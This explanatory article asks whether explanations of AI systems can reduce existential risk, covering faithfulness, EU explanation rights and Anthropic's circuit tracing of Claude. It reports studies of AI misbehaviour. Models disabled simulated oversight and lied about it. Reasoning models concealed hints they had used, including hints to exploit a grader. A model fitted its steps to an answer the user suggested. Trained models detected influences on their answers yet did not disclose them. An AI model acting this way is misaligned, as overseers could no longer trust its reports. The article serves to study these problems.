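# Whether explaining advanced AI systems can reduce existential risk

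## What counts as an explanation of an AI system, and how it could bear on existential risk

An explanation of an AI system is an account, from any source, of why the system produced an output or took an action. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software and can read them later. Language models, which power today's chatbots and software agents, have no such rules to read. Their developers adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs score well in training, and nobody writes down what those numbers jointly compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

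The hope that explanations could make AI safer predates current models. *Explainable AI* (Davey, 2017) described the work of the computer scientist Dan Weld, who wanted machines to answer questions about their decisions so that people could judge whether to let them operate alone. Davey gives the example of a program that has learned to recognise dogs only from pictures of brown and black ones. It may classify a white dog as "not a dog" with complete confidence, but an explanation that mentioned the colour would reveal the mistake.

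That is an everyday error, but proponents also claim that explanation helps prevent catastrophes. Critics doubt this because an explanation may be made up afterwards or shaped to please the listener, people may not understand it, and even a true one may not lead anyone to act.

### Existential risk and three routes to it

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes nearly this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. The second half of the definition covers outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent dystopia, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) count as an existential catastrophe in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

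One route to existential catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This becomes more likely if a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment can arise without malice. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A catastrophe would require much more than this. The system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is. Some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or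 that monitoring will catch them.

Deliberate misuse does not require misalignment, since the system may be doing exactly what its user asked. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, researchers in 2022 changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about an engineered pandemic, because a single release could spread around the world before anyone mounted a defence.

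The third route is slow. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation alone. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the related idea that losses of individual autonomy could add up and cross thresholds of this kind "highly speculative". This route also overlaps with loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both the passive ceding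 of control and the gradual growth of AI systems' economic, cultural and governmental influence as loss of control.

### Four kinds of explanation

The oldest of the four kinds in common use is a set of scores for how much each part of the input mattered. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates it with a fact-checking model that has to decide whether a passage of evidence supports a claim about the Rodney King riots. A separate program, run by whoever wants the explanation, computes the scores. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and measures the change in the output, so that the score of word $x_i$ is

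$$a_i = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } x_i),$$

where $x$ is the whole input and $\hat{y}$ the model's original answer. If the probability of "supported" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when "Rodney" goes, "Rodney" scores 0.5 (the numbers are invented). Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input's internal representation; or fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input, as the method called LIME does; or average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, which gives its Shapley value. The evidence is the model's response to variations of the input, so the scores can show that a word mattered without showing what the model did with it. Scores for single words also miss combinations. "Los Angeles County" helps to settle the claim only together with "the most populous county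 in the USA".

A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it did something. Typically the model answers first and then generates an explanation from the question and its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model probably does not look inward to do this, because it produces the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no access to information about that process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives the best reason not to dismiss self-explanations altogether. In its experiments, a second model predicted how the first would answer a related question, with and without the first model's explanation. The first model's explanations improved the predictions more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Self-explanations therefore probably contain some self-knowledge,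 but it remains unclear how much, and whether it extends to the decisions one would most want to know about.

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The model generates this reasoning from the question, then generates the answer from the question and the reasoning together. The reasoning can therefore be part of the cause of the answer, unlike a self-explanation written afterwards. Researchers introduced the technique mainly to improve performance on multi-step problems, and the readable text was a by-product. The answer may not depend on the text, and the text may omit things that influenced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can predict or detect what the model does.

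Interpretability is research that explains a model by examining its internal computation. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that stand for concepts, and for the connections by which some features produce others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this work from input scores by its aim, which is to find out what algorithm the model is running. To establish that a pattern causes a behaviour and doesn't just accompany it, researchers change the pattern directly and see whether the behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) places this approach at the centre of the field. The same techniques can be used in an alignment audit, a structured search for hidden goals or harmful tendencies in a model. However, the *International AI Safety Report* warns that they rest on major simplifying assumptions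 and can mislead people who use them wrongly.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and that the confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with none.

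Jacovi and Goldberg think even careful readers cannot tell whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not have needed the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without is not enough either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because the right answers would come with sensible-looking explanations, even though the highlights would not correspond to anything in the model's reasoning.

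A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model. One can delete the words that supposedly mattered and see whether the answer changes, or keep only those words and see whether the answer stays the same. Another test is to scramble the model's parameters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a method that gives the same explanation before and after the scrambling explains nothing about the model. Explanations in words also have to be checked against the model. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, could compare their language model Claude's account of how it adds two numbers with the computation inside it. But no single test is enough. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to others, which suggests that they measure different things.

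Since every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method may be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs and not for others. This is sensible for most purposes, but it has a drawback for existential risk, because a dangerous action might arise in a rare situation where a method that is right on ordinary inputs could be wrong.

### Post hoc, strategic and deceptive explanations

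One way an explanation can go wrong is by being post hoc, meaning that it is constructed after the decision by a process that need not have access to the decision's causes. Suppose a man cancels dinner with a friend and, when asked why, says he feels a cold coming on. He believes this, but he actually cancelled because he had a wretched day at work, and he thought of the cold only when his friend asked. People often do this without lying. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that healthy people give plausible reasons for preferring one item to another that do not match how they actually chose. A post hoc explanation can be true, since the cold might really have been why the man cancelled, but its truth is then partly luck.

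Now suppose the man knows that his reasons were a deadline, the long drive and his friend's habit of talking about house prices, but he mentions only the deadline. This is a strategic explanation, one chosen or trained for its effect on the hearer rather than its accuracy. What he says is true, but it still gives his friend the wrong idea. An AI system can give strategic explanations without intending to, because training can select for explanations that please people. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

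Finally, the man might say that his daughter has a fever, knowing that she is well. An explanation is deceptive if it is given to make the hearer believe what the speaker, or in the case of AI the system itself, represents as false. Showing that an AI system has done this requires strong evidence. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it when the researchers confronted them. This looks like deception, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) cautions against inferring a deceptive mechanism from behaviour alone. It adds that even a proven mechanism would not show that the goal behind it was the model's own if the prompt or the training could have supplied that goal, as the researchers' instructions did in these tests.

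Whether a false explanation comes from deception or from post hoc error matters a great deal for safety. A system that is hiding a plan has most to gain from a false account where a true one would get it shut down. Deceptive explanations therefore have a reason to cluster around dangerous actions, whereas post hoc errors have no particular reason to do so.

### The basic case for explanation

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) contains a short version of the argument that explanation could reduce existential risk. It examines 29 directions of AI research for their bearing on human survival, the first of which is transparency and explainability. Transparency means inspecting a system's inner workings, while explainability means saying what its decisions depended on, in the sense of which changes in the circumstances would have changed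 them.

Their first argument is that powerful systems will probably make decisions too fast for people to oversee all of them, so whoever releases such a system needs good grounds for confidence in it beforehand. The better people understand how it works, the less likely it is to surprise them, and the more likely they are to notice before release that it has a dangerous goal or is more powerful than expected. After-the-fact explanations also help people predict what the system will do next.

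The second argument is that explanation can act as a constraint. If developers require a system's behaviour to be explicable, they may rule out at least some actions that are too surprising for anyone to explain. Critch and Krueger compare this requirement to the tax records that businesses must keep, which make it at least somewhat harder to spend company resources on illegal activities.

Both arguments bear most directly on loss of control, and the second is the weaker. A bookkeeping requirement works because someone can check the books against the money. If a system can do as it likes and supply an acceptable story, the requirement constrains its stories and leaves its actions alone. Critch and Krueger saw this danger. The goal, they wrote, is "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them", and to optimise explanations for persuading people is in effect to train a system to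 deceive them whenever it has made a mistake. (On the definitions above, such explanations are strategic, and become deceptive once the system represents them as false.)

They also worried that better tools for understanding AI could let engineers build more complex systems than they otherwise could, and that the tools might then fail on the most powerful ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) goes further and raises the possibility that future systems will become so capable that people cannot understand them at all. It recommends making explainability only one part of any safety toolkit.

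### Four conditions

An explanation can prevent a catastrophe only if it is true, people understand it, it comes in time, and someone acts on it. These four conditions apply to every case below. Meeting all four is hard even when each is fairly easy to meet. To use made-up numbers, if each condition had an 80% chance of being met, given that the ones before it were met, all four would be met only about 41% of the time.

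An explanation is true in the sense used here if it is faithful to the behaviour that matters. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates this because an accurate account of what a model does under test may not hold for what it does elsewhere. In 2025 researchers found chains of thought from OpenAI's o3 model that raised the possibility that its task was a test. A false explanation can still be useful if a check exposes it, but the protection then comes from the check.

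Understanding depends on the audience, so an engineer's diagram of features may be useless to a minister. Weld told Davey that different audiences want different levels of detail, and that it is tricky to judge which simplifications are acceptable. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily.

"In time" means before the harm becomes irreversible. That could mean within seconds for an agent with access to a power grid, or within years for a decline in institutions. Governments face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society exposed.

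Of these conditions, research on explanation can do least to ensure that people act on what they learn. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people doing an annotation task were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. A company that learns something alarming about its best model may have to delay or withdraw the product to act on it, which is a far greater sacrifice than a little extra effort. Hendrycks and colleagues list the suppression of internal concerns, where somebody already has the explanation, among the ways AI developers could bring about a catastrophe.

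## European explanation rights after a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan online and a computer program turns her down within seconds, without any bank employee looking at the application. If she lives in the European Union, two laws affect what she can find out about the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The rights these laws give her concern an ordinary harm, but they are a useful first case because a person can demand an explanation and go to court to get it.

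### What the applicant can demand

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant or if she explicitly consents, but she can then ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. National law can also authorise such decisions, with its own safeguards. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

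For years lawyers disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which, unlike the articles, is not legally binding. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found no such general right and expected that the EU's highest court would have to settle how much explanation the law requires.

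The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian customer, called CK in the judgment, had wanted a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused because an automated system at the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she tried to find out why, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

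Dun & Bradstreet had only produced the score, and the phone operator had refused the contract. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note on the case by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains why this did not exempt Dun & Bradstreet. In 2023 the same court had held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

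The Court held that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it gave. The company must briefly and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a customer how much different personal data would have changed her result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

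On paper, the ruling therefore covers both truth and understanding, but checking the truth is harder. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its formula and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that its explanation could be verified. The Court did not give customers a right to such a list. Where the information includes other people's data, a regulator or court again decides what to pass on.

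The explanation also came far too late. An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law. The authority responsible for enforcing that decision then rejected CK's request, although the company had told her nothing more. The Luxembourg ruling in her dispute over a phone contract came more than five years after the 2019 decision. A process this slow is no use against a danger that has to be stopped before it does damage.

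### Article 86 and the 2026 Omnibus

*Article 86* of the AI Act goes beyond the GDPR by also covering decisions in which a person makes the final choice but relies on an AI system's output. The organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain to the affected person the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and ComplianceHub.Wiki's *EU AI Act August 2 2026* names credit decisions among them. The right doesn't cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, where a failure could do far more damage than a refused loan.

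In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act but not Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, in which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for parts with their own dates. For Annex III systems, the Omnibus moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also treats the general date as unchanged. The right has therefore formally existed since August 2026.

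The Omnibus did not change the date from which Article 86 applies, but it probably postponed most of the article's effect, so applicants may have to wait for explanations. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that its system does not yet count as one. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a scoring system in use today could remain exempt well beyond December 2027. The postponed sections also contain the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them, and few people will ask for an explanation if they do not know such a system was used.

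### Two correct explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender does comply, and that its system is as simple as possible. It computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + \text{savings},$$

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who reaches 100. The applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 20, so she scores 80.

One common way to explain the result is to compare her with a customer whom the lender approved. Each item's contribution is then

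$$c_j = w_j\,(x_j - r_j),$$

where $x_j$ is her value for item $j$, $r_j$ is the approved customer's value and $w_j$ is the weight in the formula (2 for income, 1 for savings). For a formula this simple, the Shapley values of the previous section come to exactly this when the comparison is with a single customer.

| Approved customer | Customer's score | Contribution of income | Contribution of savings |
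|---|---|---|---|
| Income 35, savings 40 | 110 | 2 × (30 − 35) = −10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Income 45, savings 20 | 110 | 2 × (30 − 45) = −30 | 20 − 20 = 0 |

Both comparisons correctly account for the 30 points between her and the approved customer. In the first, her savings are the main reason for the refusal, and in the second, her income is the only reason. Averaging them gives a third answer, −20 for income and −10 for savings. The formula doesn't determine which customer to compare her with.

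The Court suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result, but this does not settle the matter either, because several different changes would have been enough. She would have reached 100 with 10,000 euros more income, with 20,000 euros more savings, or with 5,000 euros more income and 10,000 euros more savings.

Suppose the lender fears a discrimination claim over the weight it gives to income, because women in the area earn less on average. It can pick the first customer and talk about savings instead. Everything it tells the applicant will be true, and she will probably try to save more. This explanation is strategic, but checking it against the formula would not reveal that.

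### Explainers with opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues used this kind of ambiguity to argue more generally against post hoc explanations as a legal safeguard. They distinguish cooperative situations, in which the explainer and the recipient want the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which their interests conflict. A company debugging its own model wants the most revealing explanation it can get, whereas a bank facing a customer who might sue wants an explanation she cannot contest.

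A bank that refuses a loan can influence the explanation it gives, because it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, often the comparison data, and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, even for an expert who inspects it. If they are right, nobody can show that the bank picked the wrong explanation, as long as it is consistent with the decision.

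Their experiments used small public datasets and standard models. In a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual, each describing a different change that would have reversed the decision. When they generated such explanations for a typical person under one model, fewer than half worked on a second model that had reached the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but the explanations for the same patient could be quite different. The most worrying result came from breast cancer data, where the input scores for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same type of model trained on random labels. Someone who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second model had learned nothing useful.

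Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) give a worse example in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. A lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she were a man, with nothing else changed.

Bordt and colleagues therefore advise an outside examiner to ignore the bank's explanations and test the system. Even to check that an explanation fits the system's decisions, the examiner must be able to submit cases and see the results. An examiner who can do that can also submit many applications and compare the approval rates of men and women, which is a much more direct way to find discrimination.

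This is good advice for loans. But Bordt and colleagues go too far when they conclude that post hoc explanations of single decisions are either trivial or harmful whenever interests conflict. A regulator could fix the comparison in advance, for instance by requiring lenders to compare each applicant with the most similar approved customer on an agreed measure. The lender could then no longer choose the comparison, though it could still choose the model. Explanations can also expose crude falsehoods. CK's case was stronger because what the company told her did not match what had happened to her.

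### Models that people can read from the start

If explanations added afterwards are this easy to manipulate, lenders could do without them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. The loan formula is such a model. The applicant can use it to work out both comparisons herself, so the lender no longer chooses what she hears, and a court can see how much weight the lender gives to income. The formula still doesn't tell her what the "main" reason was.

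Bordt and colleagues expected that much of their criticism would not apply to models of this kind, but they knew of no research on them in an adversarial setting. They also thought that requiring such models might hold back innovation.

Nobody has built a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, that is interpretable in Rudin's sense. The loan formula is readable partly because people decided what its inputs, such as "income" and "savings", meant before training began. A language model is given text and has to form its own features from it, because nobody knows how to write rules for summarising a contract or finding a fault in a program. With present methods, restricting the model to rules that people could read would remove most of its usefulness. Its individual operations are mostly multiplications and additions, as in the loan formula, but this doesn't help much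 because the numbers passing between them have no labels.

Rudin's argument therefore comes close to opposing any use of frontier models where the stakes are high. Bordt and colleagues accept a similar consequence for black boxes in general. They write that if society is unwilling to give the organisation using a black box any discretion, the only solution is to forbid its use. This position is consistent, but it gives no guidance to someone who has to judge a frontier model already in use.

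### What carries over to catastrophic risk

Very little of the legal right applies to existential risk, because it depends on an identifiable person who survives the harm, learns that a machine was involved, complains, and can get the decision changed. After an engineered pandemic, there would be no such decision to contest. The right might help slightly more against a gradual catastrophe, in which smaller harms weaken institutions, since it gives people some power over organisations that hand their decisions to machines. But there is only modest hope of this, especially if each complaint takes as long as CK's.

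The argument about opposed interests carries over much better. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer explanations that make it look safe. A misaligned system may itself be a second explainer with opposed interests. Bordt and colleagues regard debugging as cooperative because everyone involved wants to find the fault, but it stops being cooperative if the engineers rely on a misaligned system's own account.

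Testing exposes a biased lender because refusals are common and an examiner can invent as many applicants as she likes. It is a much less reliable remedy for catastrophic risk, because dangerous actions are rare and a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. This unreliability is the strongest reason to want an explanation of the model's internals as well as a record of its behaviour, provided that someone can check the explanation.

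The AI Act also has rules for larger dangers, which cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3* gives the threshold as $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in training. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them (including with adversarial attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also document how they built and tested the models. These duties apply before anyone has suffered harm and complained, so their timing suits catastrophic risk far better than that of Article 86. But they do not require developers to explain how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, or to show that its written reasoning is faithful.

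The 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet these duties, does not require this either. Its safety and security chapter mentions making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent, but only as an example of a measure developers might use. The preamble to the European Union's Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", although developers may rely on an adequate one to show that they comply.

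The Omnibus added a provision that comes closer to a duty to explain. It empowers the AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the Act, to order companies to provide access to the AI systems it supervises and explanations relating to them. Companies that reply with misleading information face fines. Unlike a refused applicant, the Office can ask before anyone is harmed. But even under threat of a fine, a company cannot explain why its model did something if its engineers don't know. The Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors, who could test a system themselves, much as Bordt and colleagues recommended for banks.

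## Claude's account of how it adds two numbers

Engineers who cannot say why a model did something might ask the model. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers compared a model's answer with what they had found inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, correctly added 36 and 59 but then gave a wrong account of how it had done so.

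### How the model gets to 95

The researchers found that Claude adds two numbers by running two calculations side by side, rather than by using a memorised table of sums or the school method of adding the last digits, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

One calculation estimates the size of the answer. Features that stand for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate another feature that stands for "the sum is near 92". The other calculation works out only the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and a feature for numbers ending in 9 together activate a third, which works like an entry in a memorised table and stands for an answer ending in 5. The two results then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the traced calculation corresponds to carrying a 1.

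The model also uses the table entry outside written sums. The researchers found the same feature active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the right year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Tracing the calculation

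Anthropic's researchers call their method circuit tracing. The individual numbers inside a model are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers therefore trained a substitute that approximates the output of part of the network using features that people can label. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active at a time. To label the features involved in addition, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

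For a particular prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how strongly the earlier feature $s$ is active and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later feature $t$. Adding up all the contributions to $t$ gives its total input. The result is a diagram that can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts, and people group similar features together until they can follow what remains.

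A substitute model might reach the same answer by a different method, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing the original model. When they suppressed the feature for the last digit of 36, the model confidently answered 98. This is the expected answer if it now added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the same estimate of the sum's size. By the same reasoning, suppressing the last digit of 59 should have produced 92, but it produced 91. The diagram therefore seems right about the two calculations but doesn't predict every detail of how they interact.

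Anthropic acknowledges that even for short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may come from the tool and not the model. People also need a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Why the wrong account was not a lie

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features active as before, so the model had not switched to the school method.

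The account correctly proves that 36 + 59 = 95, but it falsely describes how Claude got the answer. Nothing in training made Claude's explanation match its method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

This makes the account post hoc. It was probably not deceptive, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the model had a correct description of its method and withheld it. This argument rests mainly on how models learn, so it is a good reason to think the model was not lying, but not proof.

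The false account was also much easier to use, because Claude gave it immediately and any schoolchild could follow it. The true one required experts, special tools and hours of work.

In another example, the researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it cannot easily do, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out steps in which the cosine came to about 0.8. Internally, it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to find what the cosine would have to be. When the researchers suggested other answers, the steps led to those instead. By contrast, on a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and wrong suggestions did not change its final answer. In the cosine example, the model wrote what looks like a derivation but fitted it to the answer the user had suggested, which makes it closer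 to a strategic explanation than to an honest mistake.

### Planted hints

Researchers can catch this kind of behaviour without looking inside the model. Miles Turpin and colleagues established the usual method in 2023. They added something to a question to push the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the addition. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to apply the method to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

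*Lie to Me* (2026) uses the same six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. For instance, one hint says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Another says that the model chose C in an earlier conversation. Others put an "answer key" in tags attached to the question, or say that the automatic grader marks C as correct. All the hints for a question point to the same wrong answer so that they can be compared fairly.

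If the model chooses B without the hint and C with it, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should say so. The usual score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the explanation mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which some reasoning models denied seeing a hint in the question that they had demonstrably used. This is harder to excuse than Claude's account of the sum, because the hint was in text the models had just processed, whereas Claude may have had no access to how it adds. The hint about the grader is the most relevant to safety, because a model that follows it exploits the test instead of answering the question, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint conceals this.

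These tests do not give a single figure for how common the gap is. *Lie to Me* notes that its hints are more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, which may make models more likely to both follow and mention them. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a model's answers vary from one run to the next and can change because of a missing comma, so some switches may not be caused by the hint. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

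*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three small models, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also argues against only searching the text for the hint, since a model can mention a hint that did not influence it. This is a fair criticism of word searches, but if a professor's supposed opinion changed the answer and the text discusses only the merits of the options, the reader still has not learned why the model chose C.

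A more serious problem is that the tests only work on models that are misled by the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that better models are misled less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the company acknowledges that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

### Explanations that improve predictions

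*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore measures how much an explanation helps predict what the model will do next. It tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made and explained binary decisions, such as whether a patient described in a few lines had heart disease. Five other models then predicted its decisions in 7,000 closely related cases, most of them real records that differed from the original in at most two details.

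The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanations corrected, after subtracting any new mistakes they caused:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

For example, if the predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the gain would be 6/20, or 30%. The actual gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

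Most of this benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. Self-explanations beat other models' explanations by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. An outsider could therefore have provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, and the remaining tenth is a slim basis for a safety case.

The gain also varied widely by topic, and was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predicting models were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

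The wider pattern suggests that the model is not hiding a prejudice, though this example looks that way. In decisions about people's incomes, changing a person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing their education or occupation did. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts. If so, the misleading explanations are post hoc errors, like the account of the sum, though the dilemma shows that such errors can still conceal what an overseer would want to know.

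### Training models to explain themselves

If models have some self-knowledge, training might get them to report more of it. The difficulty is that there is no fixed answer key, because the right explanation depends on what the particular model did. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, got round this by running a small experiment for each question. To illustrate the idea, they take a story in which Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and insert the word "secretly". If the model now says that Jordan wanted to take the credit, when before it said that Jordan wanted to help, the word changed its answer. The reward is

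$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the explanation mentions the word exactly when the word changed the answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They tried this on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Before training, whether an explanation mentioned a word had almost no correlation with whether the word had mattered, so the explanations were of little use for identifying which words mattered. After training, the correlation for inserted words was 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If half the explanations mention the word, mention and influence agree in about 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

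Another of their results, which matters more for safety, is that a model can evidently learn to detect an influence on its decisions without learning to disclose it. They trained separate copies of the models to say only yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their answer. These copies became about as good at this, but when they had to explain themselves, they often wrote that the word had made no difference.

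The method has several weaknesses. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, and the researchers did not measure whether the models became worse at the task. Learning to disclose one kind of influence barely helped the models disclose another. Llama, trained on inserted words, reached a correlation of only 0.18 when the influence was a user's stated opinion, and Qwen showed no transfer. For training on users' opinions, the paper reports the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both training methods. This match is unlikely to have happened by chance, so these figures deserve little weight.

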